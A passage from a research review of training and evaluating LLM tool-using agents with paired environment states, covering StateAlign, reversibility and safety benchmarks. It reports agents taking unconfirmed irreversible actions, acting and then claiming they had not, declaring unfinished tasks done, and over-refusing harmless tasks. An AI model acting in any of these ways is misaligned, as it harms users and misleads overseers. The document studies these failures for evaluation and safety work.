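where *k* is the step at which the agent makes the call. The factor α is 1 normally and 0.5 if the agent makes unnecessary calls. The factor *c* is 1 if the agent also responds correctly to the result of the call, or if the recording ends there, and 0 otherwise. An unsuccessful attempt scores 0.

Suppose a user asks about an order without giving its number. An agent that asks for the number, receives it from the recording and then calls the tool scores 0.8, or 0.4 if it adds an unnecessary call. If the agent immediately calls the tool with an invented number, the attempt ends with a score of 0. In the paired state, where the user has given the number, calling the tool immediately scores 1.

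The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes eight attempts from each state and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When all eight get the same score, the group provides no training signal, even if some attempts reasoned well and others chose the right action by chance.

### Scoring one output under two states

The contrast signal can still separate such attempts. It takes the text that the agent generated, both reasoning and tool calls, and compares how well each token (a word or part of a word) fits the agent's own state and the paired state. The score for a token *y* is

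*r* = log π₀(*y* | *h*, *z*, *p*) − log π₀(*y* | *h̃*, *z̃*, *p*),

cut off at −1 and 1. Here π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before training, *h* is the agent's context and *h̃* is the paired one. The prefix *p* is what came before the token in the agent's attempt. The terms *z* and *z̃* are short descriptions of the right course of action in each state, which the frozen copy receives and the agent does not.

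In one recorded pair, a user asks when an image was created, omitting the image's ID in one state and giving it as 7890 in the other. In the state without the ID, the agent wrote "Wait, the user didn't", and the next token was "mention". Suppose the frozen copy gives this token a probability of 0.6 when the ID is missing and 0.3 when the user has supplied it. The score is log(0.6/0.3), or about 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the agent goes on to speculate that it already knows the ID, and a token in that speculation has a probability of 0.1 without the ID and 0.2 with it, the score is about −0.69 and training makes that token less likely. A token that is equally likely in both states scores zero.

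All eight attempts at this task earned 0.8, so the outcome reward could not separate them, but the contrast signal could. In one attempt, recognising that the ID was missing scored above zero, and guessing that it was known scored below zero. In another, most of the reasoning scored close to zero. Lu and colleagues checked 50 groups of tied attempts and found that the attempts' average contrast scores differed in every group.

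The full training objective is the outcome signal plus 0.1 times the contrast signal. The contrast signal is related to Teney and colleagues' gradient supervision, but it neither encourages nor discourages reasoning that fits both states equally well. It should therefore be less likely than gradient supervision to make an agent neglect facts that the two states share.

The descriptions *z* and *z̃* make the signal harder to interpret because each gives the frozen copy the right action, so part of the score may come from that hint rather than from the edited state. Lu and colleagues did not train a version without the hints.

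### What the edited states and the contrast signal added

Their ablations test the data and the contrast signal separately. The main measure is accuracy on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), where an agent works through a conversation by calling tools. A second test, with 296 examples in each condition, measures how often a model invents tool use when it has no tool at all or only an irrelevant one. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, in percent:

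| Training | Multi-turn accuracy | Invented tool use, no tool | Invented tool use, irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 59.8 | 28.2 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, original data | 47.2 | 63.3 | 37.2 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, edited states | 51.9 | 55.6 | 26.6 |
| ToolRL reward, original data | 48.9 | 58.7 | 31.1 |
| ToolRL reward, edited states | 53.0 | 55.5 | 29.8 |
| Outcome reward, edited states | 53.0 | 62.2 | 30.3 |
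| Outcome reward and contrast signal, edited states | 55.2 | 56.1 | 25.0 |

Switching from the original data to the edited states raised accuracy by more than 4 points and reduced invented tool use. This held for both the right-or-wrong reward, which judges only the next step, and the reward from ToolRL, an earlier method. Training on the original data with the right-or-wrong reward had made invented tool use more common than in the untrained model, so better task performance can come with less restraint.

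Adding the contrast signal to the outcome reward raised accuracy by another 2.2 points, from 53.0% to 55.2%. It also cut the rate of invented tool use when no tool was available from 62.2% to 56.1%. For this model, that reduction mostly undid harm caused by the new outcome reward, which had raised the rate from the untrained model's 59.8%. Both simpler rewards had already lowered it to about 55.5% on the same states.

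It helped the other two sizes of Qwen3 more. The rate of invented tool use when no tool was available fell from 54.7% to 44.1% with 4 billion parameters, and from 56.9% to 45.0% with 14 billion. Both final rates are below those of the untrained models (49.9% and 53.9%). Accuracy rose by only 1.4 and 0.5 points.

Lu and colleagues evaluated the same trained model six times and report standard deviations in accuracy of 0.5 to 1.8 points. These measure noise in the evaluation but not how much accuracy would vary across training runs, so a gain of 2.2 points is weak evidence.

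### Getting both states right

The pairs with a missing value, which came from tasks outside the training data, give a more direct test. "Both right" here multiplies a model's success rates in the two states of a pair and averages the result over all pairs:

| Model | Asks after noting that the value is missing | Calls the right function when the value is present | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 68.8 | 97.7 | 63.5 |
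| ToolRL | 70.4 | 97.9 | 65.1 |
| LoopTool | 80.6 | 98.0 | 75.4 |
| StateAlign | 83.2 | 97.1 | 76.9 |

StateAlign taught the model to ask more often without making it much more hesitant when it had what it needed. But LoopTool, a version of the same model that other researchers trained, came within 1.5 points of StateAlign. LoopTool's data has no linked pairs. The right step is to make a call in an estimated 87% of its examples and to ask the user a question in only about 1.3%. An agent can therefore gain most of this ability without paired states and with few examples of asking. When it had no tool, LoopTool was worse at holding back and invented tool use 64.3% of the time.

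The best evidence for the contrast signal comes from 300 pairs of states, where the agent has a value in one state and must look it up in the other. The untrained model got both states right in 73.2% of pairs. Training on the edited states with the outcome reward alone raised this to 80.2%, and adding the contrast signal raised it to 85.8%. These pairs came from the training pool, though, so the agent may have practised on the same tasks.

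In a small test, Lu and colleagues also deleted parts of the conversation that were irrelevant to the next step and checked whether the model still chose the same type of action. Across four models, it did so in 92.6% to 96.2% of comparisons. They did not use irrelevant edits in training.

### The controls that would isolate pairing

Replacing the original data with the edited states gives the agent both members of many pairs, but it also gives the agent more practice at not calling a tool. In the original data for the right-or-wrong reward, an estimated 1.3% of examples had no suitable tool and 7.1% lacked a value the user needed to supply. In the edited data, those shares rose to 6.5% and 13.1%. In the ToolRL comparison, the amount of data also grew, from 4,000 examples to more than 30,000. Either difference could explain the gains. The size-matched comparisons for text showed how much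 of an apparent benefit can disappear.

The agent trained with the outcome reward alone doesn't settle the matter, because it practised on the same states, including the pairs. Comparing it with the StateAlign agent is also imperfect, because StateAlign reserves a fifth of each training batch for paired states in which the agent has succeeded, so the two agents trained on slightly different mixtures.

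Two further experiments would separate the effect of pairing from that of coverage. One would keep the number of states of each kind but take every state from a different recorded task, so that no state appears alongside its counterpart. The other would keep the pairs in the data but compute the contrast signal against a state from an unrelated task, much as Teney and colleagues paired reviews at random. If StateAlign outperformed both variants, the difference could be attributed to pairing itself. Lu and colleagues report neither experiment, so their study shows that this training package works but does not establish that the pairs are the reason.

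### Missing information is a different problem from danger

None of StateAlign's five states concerns harm, permission or whether the agent can undo an action. Both versions of the archive folder would count as ready under its definitions, because the user has named the folder, the deletion tool is available and the job is not yet done.

The outcome reward would discourage the agent from checking. Deleting the folder immediately would score 1. Opening the backup log first would add a step and an unnecessary call, and so score at most 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The penalty makes sense when the worst outcome is wasted effort, but a reward for dangerous tasks would have to treat a safety check as a necessary call.

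One of the study's successful examples shows a similar bias towards action. An agent tries to start a car and learns that the doors must be locked. The untrained model reports this and asks whether to lock them. The StateAlign model locks the doors, tries again, learns that it must press the brake pedal, presses it and starts the engine. That is the better response for a car, but clearing an obstacle without asking would be risky if the obstacle were a permission setting or a safety interlock.

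Other researchers have built pairs that concern danger. Yang and colleagues used theirs to train a separate rewriter, not the agent. *AURA-Eval* (2026) uses pairs only for testing. It keeps every thought and action in a record of an agent's run but slightly changes the user's messages or the environment's responses, so that the same behaviour turns from safe to unsafe or the reverse. In the unsafe version, every way of fulfilling the request is dangerous, and the agent should refuse, warn or intervene. Such pairs would suit StateAlign's contrast signal, which also needs one output and two contexts.

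### Lessons that stay with their cue

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, trained agents to take care with irreversible actions. They built a simulated office and online shop in which every tool has a label for its effect. The agent can move a calendar event and correct the change later, but sending an email or paying for an order is irreversible, so the agent must first propose it and wait for the user to confirm. Software replays the agent's calls to check whether it followed this rule.

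They trained small models, mainly Qwen3-4B, on correct runs in the office. Before training, the model took 94 irreversible actions without confirmation in 498 office tasks, and after training it took none. In the shop, whose tools never appeared in training, success rose from 74% to between 79% and 83%, depending on the training data. But unconfirmed payments, cancellations and refunds also rose, from 7 to between 24 and 37 in 547 tasks. The model had become better at completing tasks with unfamiliar tools, but had not learned to ask for confirmation when using them.

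They then tried training on pairs of actions. Each pair consists of a good and a bad next step at the same point in a task, such as asking for confirmation and deleting straight away. The state is therefore the same in both members, and only the action differs. As a control, another copy of the model trained for the same number of steps on good examples alone:

| Further training | Success on harder office tasks | Success in the shop | Unconfirmed irreversible actions in the shop |
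|---|---|---|---|
| Good examples only | 81.3% | 83.7% | 24 |
| With unlikelihood training | 77.8% | 62.9% | 16 |
| With negative preference optimisation | 77.4% | 71.3% | 16 |
| With direct preference optimisation | 78.7% | 67.1% | 5 |

The first two pair-based methods make the bad step less likely, and the third makes the good step more likely relative to the bad one. None of the three had a higher success rate than the control. Direct preference optimisation produced the most careful agent in the shop, but its task completion rate was 17 points lower. The number of unconfirmed actions was also unstable, rising from 16 to 53 when the researchers repeated negative preference optimisation with a different random seed.

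Two of their other experiments edited the state. In the first, they removed the required tool from a tenth of the office tasks, so that the agent had to decline. This is the same edit as StateAlign's "no suitable tool". It did not teach the agent to decline requests for which the available tools looked relevant but could not do the job. The agent declined 75.0% of these requests, the same as when it was trained without the edited tasks, while the untrained model declined 88.8%.

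In the second experiment, Kovalenko and Redchych added 1,500 examples of the missing kind, with tools that were close to the request but could not serve it. The rate of correct refusals rose to 89.6%. But in the shop, unconfirmed irreversible actions rose from 24 to 64, and success on refunds of delivered orders fell from 86% to 5%. The researchers suggest that contrasting "this tool fits, so call it" with "this tool doesn't fit, so decline" improved that one decision but suppressed the confirmation that should come before a call.

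Joshi and He saw a similar trade-off between edit types in text. The trade-off is more worrying in agents because it weakened the skill that prevents irreversible mistakes. These experiments don't test pairing either, since the edited tasks replaced other examples instead of appearing beside their originals.

### Tool names as shortcuts

Agents can also come to depend on the names of their tools. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents trained to imitate recorded runs of stronger models by renaming the available actions in 16 test environments. The tasks and each action's effects and written description stayed the same. One version used synonyms, such as "press" for "click", and the other used meaningless symbols. Both are irrelevant edits for an agent that understands its tools.

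AgentLM-14b, which had trained on recordings that included the simulated shop WebShop, scored 61.2 there with the original names. It scored 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols. It is an old model, built on Llama 2, but newer ones show a milder form of the problem. Gu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B before and after training on recorded runs. The scores with new names below are averages of the two versions:

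| Environment | Original names, before → after training | New names, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (shopping) | 10.8 → 86.4 | 13.9 → 82.6 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 60.1 → 86.2 | 53.0 → 63.3 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 46.0 → 51.0 | 49.5 → 37.0 |

An ordinary test, which uses the original names, would have shown that training improved the agent in WebShop, SciWorld and ALFWorld. With new names, the agent kept nearly all of the improvement in WebShop but less than half in SciWorld. In ALFWorld, training helped slightly with the original names but made the agent considerably worse with new ones.

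The trained agents often continued to use names that no longer existed. One repeated "click" although the environment's feedback listed only "find" and "press" as valid. Untrained agents almost never did this, and most kept their scores when the names changed. Exceptions included GPT-5-mini, whose WebShop score fell from 36.2 to 1.3 when the names were symbols.

To measure the attachment, Gu and colleagues offered each action under both its old name and a synonym, and counted how often an agent used each. Their interface reliance score is

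*IR* = exp(average over tasks of log((*n*<sub>old</sub> + 1) / (*n*<sub>new</sub> + 1))).

A score of 1 means no preference between the old and new names. An agent that used the old name nine times in each task and never used the new one would score 10. On ALFWorld, GPT-3.5 scored 0.96 and the trained AgentLM-70b scored 9.91. On WebShop, AgentLM-70b scored 0.93, which suggests no preference, but changing the names still cut its success there from 50.2 to 2.3 or less.

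Pairing states does not remove this shortcut, because the tools have the same names in both states. An agent could learn the right response to each state and still get both wrong after a developer renames a tool. Varying the names is the obvious remedy, but a little variation may not be enough. Kovalenko and Redchych renamed the office tools in a third of their simulated training runs and described each tool's effect in its description. Unconfirmed irreversible actions in the shop fell from 24 to 19, but the drop in violations per task was not statistically significant.

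### Safety training without matched states

Researchers have also trained agents for safety without matched states, which provides a baseline for paired training. In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025) labelled user requests as benign, malicious or sensitive. They rewarded the agent for carrying out benign requests, refusing malicious ones, and asking for confirmation before acting on sensitive ones. Because the labels apply to requests, an agent can earn much of the reward by reacting to alarming words without examining the environment.

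Their method contains one true state contrast, though they don't present it as one. When the agent asks for confirmation, the simulated user answers "yes" or "no" at random. The agent earns its reward only if it acts after a "yes" and doesn't act after a "no". The correct action for the same request therefore depends on a reply that the agent sees only if it asks.

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) compares outputs instead of states. Its agents plan, may write out a safety check, and then act or refuse. An agent attempts each training task four times, and a language model compares every pair of attempts and picks the safer and more appropriate one. An attempt earns 1 point for each comparison it wins and half a point for each tie. The agent never has to handle a nearly identical task in which the other choice would be right.

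The researchers tested the agents on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks and harmless counterparts that differ only in intent. The difference between the two refusal rates, in percentage points, indicates how well an agent tells them apart:

| Model | Harmful tasks refused, before → after training | Harmless tasks refused, before → after training | Difference, before → after training |
|---|---|---|---|
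| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 61 → 72 |
| Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 51 → 69 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 73 → 66 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98% → 98% | 34% → 39% | 64 → 59 |

Training without matched states thus made two models better at distinguishing harmful from harmless tasks and the other two worse. Phi-4 shows why both columns matter. It became less safe on harmful tasks, and attacks hidden in its instructions succeeded 28% of the time, up from 19%. But it had been refusing many harmless tasks before training and now refused fewer of them, so it distinguished the two kinds of task better overall.

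Agarwal and colleagues also got such results without training, by giving GPT-4o the same instructions and a tool for refusing. Its refusals rose from zero to 92% of harmful tasks and 19% of harmless ones. That 73-point difference is larger than any of the four trained models reached. An experiment with paired states would need a similar comparison to show that training adds something that better instructions cannot.

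It would also need several training runs. Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B six more times with identical settings. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how far an agent carries out harmful tasks, the untrained model scored 0.18, and the six trained versions scored between 0.03 and 0.15. A researcher who trained only one version could have reported either a large effect or almost none.

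## Which lessons carry over to pairs of environment states

The lessons about testing from research on text carry over well to pairs of environment states, and experiments with agents support most of them. The lessons about training rest mainly on analogy, because none of the agent studies has separated the effect of pairing from the effect of practising on more varied states.

| Finding from text | Does it apply to state pairs? | Evidence |
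|---|---|---|
| Tests on pairs expose blanket habits that single scores hide | Yes | Agent experiments |
| Training on pairs weakens a shortcut that both members share | Probably | Arithmetic and analogy |
| Training on one kind of edit can leave other features neglected | Probably | Analogy, and one agent study that did not use pairs |
| The edits themselves can become cues | Probably | Analogy, though agents do come to rely on tool names |
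| Training only on label-changing edits can make a model too sensitive | Possibly | Analogy |
| Much of the gain can disappear when training sets are the same size | Unknown | No agent experiment |
| Stronger models gain less | Possibly | Weak evidence from text and agents |

### A shortcut in 200 archive folders

Suppose a company has records of 200 requests to clear an archive folder. In 100 of them the backup passed verification, so the agent should delete the files. In the other 100 it failed, so the agent should leave the files in place and ask. Backups fail more often on the company's busy production servers, so the word "production" appears in the folder's path in 90 of the risky cases and 10 of the safe ones.

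An agent could follow a simple rule: ask if the path contains "production", and delete otherwise.

| | Backup verified | Backup failed |
|---|---|---|
| "Production" in the path | 10 needless questions | 90 correct questions |
| No "production" in the path | 90 correct deletions | 10 wrong deletions |

The rule is right in 180 of the 200 cases, or 90%, although the agent never opens the backup log.

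Copying every case and reversing the result of the backup, while leaving the path and everything else unchanged, gives 200 pairs. The rule leads to the same action in both states of a pair, so it is right in exactly one of them. Its accuracy drops to 50% and its contrast consistency to zero. "Production" now appears in 100 of the 200 risky states and 100 of the 200 safe ones, so an agent trained on these pairs gains nothing by using the word.

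The company has to edit the risky cases as well as the safe ones. If it made risky copies of only the 100 safe cases and added them to the original data, the word "production" would still be a useful clue to risk, because 100 of the 110 states with the word would be risky, compared with 100 of the 190 without it.

Agent experiments support using such pairs as tests. Liu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues used matched tasks to expose agents that lean heavily towards acting or towards holding back. The claim about training is an inference, because none of these researchers planted a misleading word in the training states and checked whether pairs removed its influence. Gu and colleagues did show that training can tie an agent to the names of its tools, so agents do learn surface cues.

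### More than one reason to stop

In text, a classifier can learn to ignore a robust feature that editors never change. The problem differs slightly for agents. Deleting the archive is right only if a backup exists, the files belong to the user, and the path leads where it appears to lead. Changing the backup changes the right action only when the other conditions already hold, so a correctly labelled set of backup pairs contains no shared folders. The rule "delete if the backup is verified" is then right in every training state, and whether the agent would avoid deleting a colleague's files depends on what it learned elsewhere.

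The dataset should therefore vary the decisive condition:

| Decisive condition | The agent should proceed | The agent should stop and ask |
|---|---|---|
| Backup | Verified | Failed |
| Ownership | All the files belong to the user | A colleague also keeps files there |
| Location | The path leads to an ordinary folder | The path now leads to shared results |
| Recipient, for the request "Send the archive to the review list" | Everyone on the list works for the company | The list includes an outside address |

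Suppose a test has 50 pairs of each of the four kinds, and an agent checks only the backup. It gets both states right in all 50 backup pairs. In the other 150 pairs the backup is always verified, so the agent proceeds in both states and is right in only one. Its accuracy is 62.5% and its consistency is 25%. On a test made only of backup pairs, both would be 100%.

To find out whether an agent has learned something general, the company can train it on three kinds of pair and test it on the fourth. Success on the fourth kind would suggest that the agent looks for whatever could make an action harmful, instead of running through three memorised checks. One kind may be easy, so it is better to train four times, leaving out a different kind each time.

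Averaged over Liu and colleagues' 17 models, consistency ranged from 28% when the agent had to notice conflicting records to 67% when it lacked a tool it needed. An agent's success with one reason to stop is therefore poor evidence that it will succeed with another. Kovalenko and Redchych also found that practice at declining unsuitable requests made an agent less likely to ask for confirmation before irreversible actions. Neither study tested agents on a kind of pair missing from their training, so the case for such tests still rests mainly on Joshi and He's work with text.

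### Keeping the edit from becoming the cue

If the script that creates risky states always adds a warning field to the backup log, an agent can learn to react to the field instead of the backup, just as it might learn to stop at the word "FAILED".

One remedy is to give both states the same fields and change only the values. Another is to edit in both directions, so that the extra record makes deletion risky in half of the pairs (for instance, a record that a later backup failed) and safe in the other half (a record confirming a second copy). The rule "ask if there is an extra record" is then right 50% of the time, compared with 100% if every extra record signals danger.

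A dataset that represents danger only through bad values can miss cases where agents act without necessary information, as an experiment by Lin and colleagues shows. They took 43 tasks that called for a single action and made one decisive record unavailable, without changing the request or the tools. Three agents each still acted in 20 to 23 of the tasks, or 66 cases in total. In 65 of those cases, the agent had called the tool that should have returned the record. For 22 of the tasks, the researchers also made a version in which the record contradicted a requirement. The contradictory record reduced action by 55 to 70 percentage points, compared with 37 to 45 points for the missing record. The archive dataset should therefore include folders with no backup log as well as folders with a failed backup.

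The wording around a missing record matters too. When the person making the request claimed that someone had already checked the record and found it satisfactory, the same agents acted in only 6 to 10 of the 43 tasks. The claim may have drawn attention to the gap. If a script added a sentence like this to every risky state, agents could learn to use the sentence as their cue that a state is risky.

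A test on partial input can find such leaks. Because the request is the same in both states of a pair, the test should show a classifier the whole state except the decisive value. The classifier can still use field names, record counts, timestamps and file sizes. If it scores well above 50% on folders it did not train on, the edits have left detectable differences elsewhere in the state.

*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), which tests agents that control robots, uses a related definition. Let *I* be the instruction, *K* the agent's general knowledge and *O* what it observes. The function *h* is 1 if the information is enough to conclude that the instruction is unsafe, and 0 otherwise. A case counts as grounded in the environment if

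*h*(*I*, *K*) = 0 and *h*(*I*, *K*, *O*) = 1.

In one example, the robot is told to flip a switch. The switch supplies power to a soldering iron, which has been left lying on a desk made of wood. The test with a hidden value adds the stricter requirement that *h* also be 0 when *O* lacks the decisive fact.

### Adding edits that should change nothing

Backup pairs alone cannot show whether an agent stops for the wrong reasons. To test this, add an irrelevant edit to a copy of each state:

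| State | Right action | Agent that asks whenever it finds "FAILED" |
|---|---|---|
| Backup verified | Delete | Right |
| Backup verified, but another folder's backup failed | Delete | Wrong |
| Backup failed | Ask | Right |
| Backup failed, but another folder's backup is verified | Ask | Right |

This agent gets every ordinary pair right. With the irrelevant edits, its accuracy drops to 75%, and it never gets all four states right.

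Yang and colleagues found that agents are often needlessly cautious on permitted tasks that look risky, but nobody has traced this caution to training on pairs. The concern that such training might cause it is extrapolated from text, where training on label-changing edits made a hate speech classifier more sensitive to synonyms. Adding irrelevant edits to the training may help, but that suggestion is also extrapolated from text.

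Irrelevant records can also waste an agent's effort without changing its decision. In Lin and colleagues' tasks with a missing record, adding irrelevant records led agents to make 1.0 to 1.2 more lookups per task on average, but did not clearly change how often they acted. A test should therefore count lookups as well as final actions.

A change to an agent's environment can leave the right result the same but require different steps to reach it. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) built 519 pairs of web tasks in which the request and the required result stayed fixed but the website changed. In some, the page showed the user's data as saved although the server had stored nothing. Six agents' pass rates fell by an average of 22.9 percentage points. In a smaller study with 140 of the tasks, people's first-attempt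 pass rate fell by 10.0 points.

In three quarters of their failures on the changed sites, the agents declared the task finished although a required change was missing. A text classifier does not have this problem because it does not need to check that its answer took effect. The agent therefore has to adapt to the website changes to reach the same result, so they are not irrelevant edits.

### Comparing pairs with the same number of unpaired states

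The 200 archive pairs contain 400 states, so the fair baseline is 400 unpaired states with the same mix of right actions and decisive conditions. Because code can write the states, the company can also compare the pairs with unpaired states whose server names are assigned at random, which is difficult to do with text. Random assignment breaks the link between "production" and failed backups without creating any pairs.

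| Training set of 400 states | Number of folders | "Production" among risky and safe states |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, as collected | 400 | 90% and 10% |
| Unpaired, with server names assigned at random | 400 | About 50% and 50% |
| Paired | 200 | Exactly 50% and 50% |

Random names remove only the shortcut someone has noticed. Pairs also balance every other detail the script leaves alone, such as file sizes and the time of the request. But the unpaired sets contain twice as many different folders. If the set with random names worked as well as the pairs, the company could skip pairing and collect more varied folders instead.

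A second comparison should hold the budget constant. Khashabi and colleagues found that edited questions were better value than new ones because they were cheaper. The case for editing may be stronger for agents, since copying a folder and changing a log entry costs almost nothing once a simulated environment exists.

### Writing states and checking labels with code

Several recent projects provide tools for building such pairs. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) defines a task by a request, a starting environment, a target final state and a program that verifies the result. Its agents work with real files, email and calendars. *State2State* (2026) turns observations made while exploring an environment into targets, so each target is known to be reachable. It resets the environment to its original configuration before training on a task. A researcher can also use this kind of reset to start two runs from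 states that differ only in the decisive condition.

Another approach needs no working software. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) uses a text file to describe the objects, actions and hidden rules of a small world, and a language model to simulate how that world responds. In one scenario, the agent is asked to delete old documents to free up space, and one scoring criterion requires it to check the backup service before deleting anything. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every criterion in 48.3% of 205 scenarios.

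That figure does not estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use. A language model revised each scenario until another model failed it, and the researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. Gardner and colleagues had kept models out of the editing to avoid this kind of selection.

A script can check part of a label by running the action. For an archive pair, it can delete the files in a copy of each environment, try to restore them from the backup and compare the result with the originals. The restored files should match the originals in only one of the two states.

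But an action can run and still be wrong. Liu and colleagues ran a correct solution for each task in which the agent should act, and rejected the pair if the solution failed. This test could not check the tasks in which the agent should hold back, because a deletion runs even on a folder that has no backup. For those tasks, they had language models search for reasons why the label might be wrong. Three people then reviewed 100 sampled pairs and judged 94% to 98% of them well designed.

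### Whether an action can be undone depends on the state

*Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021) provides a precise way to describe the archive pair. It uses STRIPS, a standard notation in automated planning that gives each action preconditions and effects. An action is uniformly φ-reversible if one fixed sequence of actions undoes it in every state that satisfies the condition φ. For the archive, φ is "a complete, verified backup exists" and the sequence is to restore the files from that backup. The two states in the pair differ in whether φ holds.

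Work on language-model agents often treats reversibility as a property of the tool instead. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those an agent can undo exactly, those it can make up for at a cost, and those that are irreversible. Their example of an irreversible action is "deleted unique data without backup", which describes a state as well as a tool. Yet they measure a task's flexibility by the share of its tools in the first two classes, which would be the same in both archive states.

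Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested recovery by carrying it out. They count a change as restorable only if someone has saved the earlier state, the agent has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen the change. In one experiment, an agent's edit to a file was followed by an attempt to restore a saved copy:

| What happened after the agent's edit | Restoring the saved copy | Removing only the agent's edit |
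|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Recovers the original file | Recovers the original file |
| A colleague edited another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Keeps the colleague's work |
| A colleague edited the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Stops and leaves the file as it is |

Each result held for all four test files. Closing a browser tab gave equally varied results. Reopening the tab recovered an unsaved draft from a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. All three browsers lost the draft when it was in a rich-text editor.

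These experiments suggest new decisive conditions, such as whether a colleague has edited a file since the agent did. They also show how an automatic check can fail, because a script that only compared the restored file with the original would approve a recovery that erased the colleague's work.

Undoing an action may also be possible but expensive. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) gives the example of a shopping agent for which returning an item costs 10 units and every other step costs 1. To get back to a full shopping cart after placing an order, the agent must cancel the order or return the item, then search for the item again and add it to the cart. This costs 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 before the item ships and 10 + 1 + 1 = 12 afterwards.

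Those are the recovery costs if everything goes well. But the item may sell out each time the agent tries to add it, so the recovery cost has no upper limit. Adding an item to the cart has a recovery cost of at most 1 unit. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask a person before taking an action whose recovery cost has no acceptable limit. Under that policy, two paired states that differ only in recovery cost could require different actions.

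### After the first different action

A text classifier gives each text one label, so the two members of a pair stay comparable. But an agent's actions change what it sees next. It sees an empty folder if it deletes the archive, or the user's reply if it asks a question. From then on, the two runs differ in much more than the backup.

A training signal that compares the two states should therefore stop near the point where the runs separate. Lu and colleagues apply such a signal only up to the main tool call, and train the agent's response to the result with the outcome reward alone. Their training also relies on recorded replies from users and tools, so the agent cannot see the consequences of actions that are missing from the recordings.

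Saved checkpoints could fill that gap. *CHILL-Harness* (2026) saves the agent's context and the state of its environment and tools, then restores them to run two alternatives separately from the same point. It compares ways of organising an agent's work, but the same method could compare deleting with asking in a single archive state.

A test should also record the agent's first irreversible action, because a score based on its final message would miss two kinds of failure. Liu and colleagues observed seven models cancel a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs in which the agent should have held back, it acted and then claimed it had not.

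### Learning to look

We can learn little from the text experiments about when an agent should look something up, which is a large part of the difficulty for agents. Lin and colleagues gave three agents the same single-action cases in two forms. The agents were right at least 95% of the time when they only had to judge a proposed action, but completed at most 52% of the cases when they had to investigate and act.

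Pairing does not solve this directly. The two archive states look identical until the agent opens the backup log, so comparing them cannot favour opening it, but the outcome reward can. Suppose a correct final action earns 1 point, a wrong one earns nothing, and opening the log subtracts 0.1 points. An agent that always opens the log earns 0.9 on average, while one that always deletes without looking earns 0.5 on balanced pairs, so training strongly favours opening the log. If only 2% of the training states were risky, always deleting would earn 0.98, and training would discourage opening the log.

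Balanced pairs may therefore help teach agents to investigate, even if the comparison within each pair adds nothing. A dataset of unpaired states with the same share of risky cases would have the same advantage.

### Wrong deletions and needless questions

A sentiment classifier usually loses the same amount for either kind of mistake. For the archive agent, a wrong deletion may destroy months of work, while a needless question takes the user a few seconds. Consistency ignores this difference. Suppose 2% of 10,000 folders have failed backups, and compare two agents whose mistakes in the two states are unrelated:

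| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong deletions when the backup failed | 5% | 1% |
| Needless questions when the backup is verified | 5% | 20% |
| Consistency on pairs | 90% | 79% |
| Wrong deletions in 10,000 requests | 10 | 2 |
| Needless questions in 10,000 requests | 490 | 1,960 |
| Total cost if a wrong deletion is 100 times as bad as a question | 1,490 | 2,160 |
| Total cost if it is 1,000 times as bad | 10,490 | 3,960 |

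Agent A has higher consistency, but Agent B is the better choice if a wrong deletion is 1,000 times as bad as a needless question. A tester should therefore weight each error rate by how harmful that error is and how often its situation arises in the setting where the agent will work.

Current agents do not seem to adjust much to the stakes. Liu and colleagues found that models refused in 63.0% of cases where they should have held back from changing something and in 62.0% of cases where the task only called for a report. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) instead builds the difference in stakes into the software. A cheap model carries out steps that only read information, because the system can discard a wrong read. A stronger model takes over before any step that changes something.

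Asking before every change is a disruptive way to be safe. When Waghmare and Sufi applied that rule to recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they found it would have interrupted 652 of 770 successful, harmless runs at least once. In Yang and colleagues' tests, adding a program that screens tool calls hardly changed GPT-5.5's safety on forbidden tasks that looked routine, but it lowered the model's completion rate on permitted tasks that looked risky by more than 10 points, to 18.2%.

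### Will stronger models gain less?

Among the five models Lu and colleagues trained, the weakest gained the most and the strongest gained the least, which resembles the pattern Joshi and He saw with BERT and RoBERTa. Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest before training, rose from 8.0% to 26.1% on multi-turn tasks. Granite-4.2-8B, the strongest, rose from 49.4% to 53.8%. The three Qwen3 models started between them and gained 7 to 10 points. These figures compare trained models with untrained ones, so they don't show whether the benefit of pairing shrinks as models get stronger. The strongest current agents also have less room to improve on some tests, such as Wang and colleagues' NFT benchmark.

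However, more capable models are not always better at holding back. Liu and colleagues found that later models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families were better than earlier ones at tasks that required action but worse at tasks that required holding back. Across all 17 models, success on one member of a pair was weakly negatively correlated with success on the other (−0.10 on average). A stronger model may therefore still benefit from practice on paired states, mainly to learn when to stop.
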